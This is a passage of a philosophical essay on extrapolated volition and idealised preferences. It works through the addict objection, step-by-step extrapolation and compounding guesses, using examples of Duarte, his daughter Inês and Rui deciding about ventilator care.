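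Yudkowsky also doubts that the right verdict on a life is the one you would give after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would approve of taking it, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would prefer to have his possible futures judged by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he may have later. Bykvist wanted each possible self to judge only its own life, and had to assume that the attitudes were autonomous to exclude cases like this. Yudkowsky's approach excludes the addict more simply, but it could also exclude Hawkins's beginner, who doesn't yet care about something she would flourish by doing. Yudkowsky grants that he has moved the problem rather than solved it.

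### One small step at a time

Muehlhauser and Williamson report that, under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would extrapolate our volition once and then act on the result. It may seem safer to take small steps, each approved in turn, as Inês might when improving herself. With Duarte, we might first correct his belief about ventilators, then let this better-informed Duarte decide whether to meet people who have recovered from strokes, and so on. If some version of him objects to the next step, we stop there.

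An addict may endorse his addiction once he has it, so asking him afterwards offers no protection. We have to ask him before the change. Even then, each of a hundred successive versions of Duarte might approve of the next small change, while the first would be appalled by the hundredth. We could let the first Duarte veto the whole sequence, but we extrapolated because he was ignorant. As a compromise, we could let him veto changes to his aims but not corrections of fact, though this would work only to the extent that we can tell the two apart.

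Small steps have another drawback when the person can't speak, because Inês has to guess whether her father would endorse each one. Suppose each guess independently has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that ten guesses are all right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Her first guess, that he would want to know the truth about ventilators, is very safe, but by the tenth she may be attributing preferences to him that he would never have had. This is a reason to extrapolate only as far as the decision requires, even if more steps would in principle bring her closer to his informed self.

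Most of this is unnecessary when the person can answer. Anyone who sees a man pick up the glass can say "that's bleach", and he will put it down. The man takes this single step of extrapolation himself, so nobody has to predict whether he would endorse it. Similarly, Rui could have told his father a year ago how often people do come off ventilators, and then asked him again.
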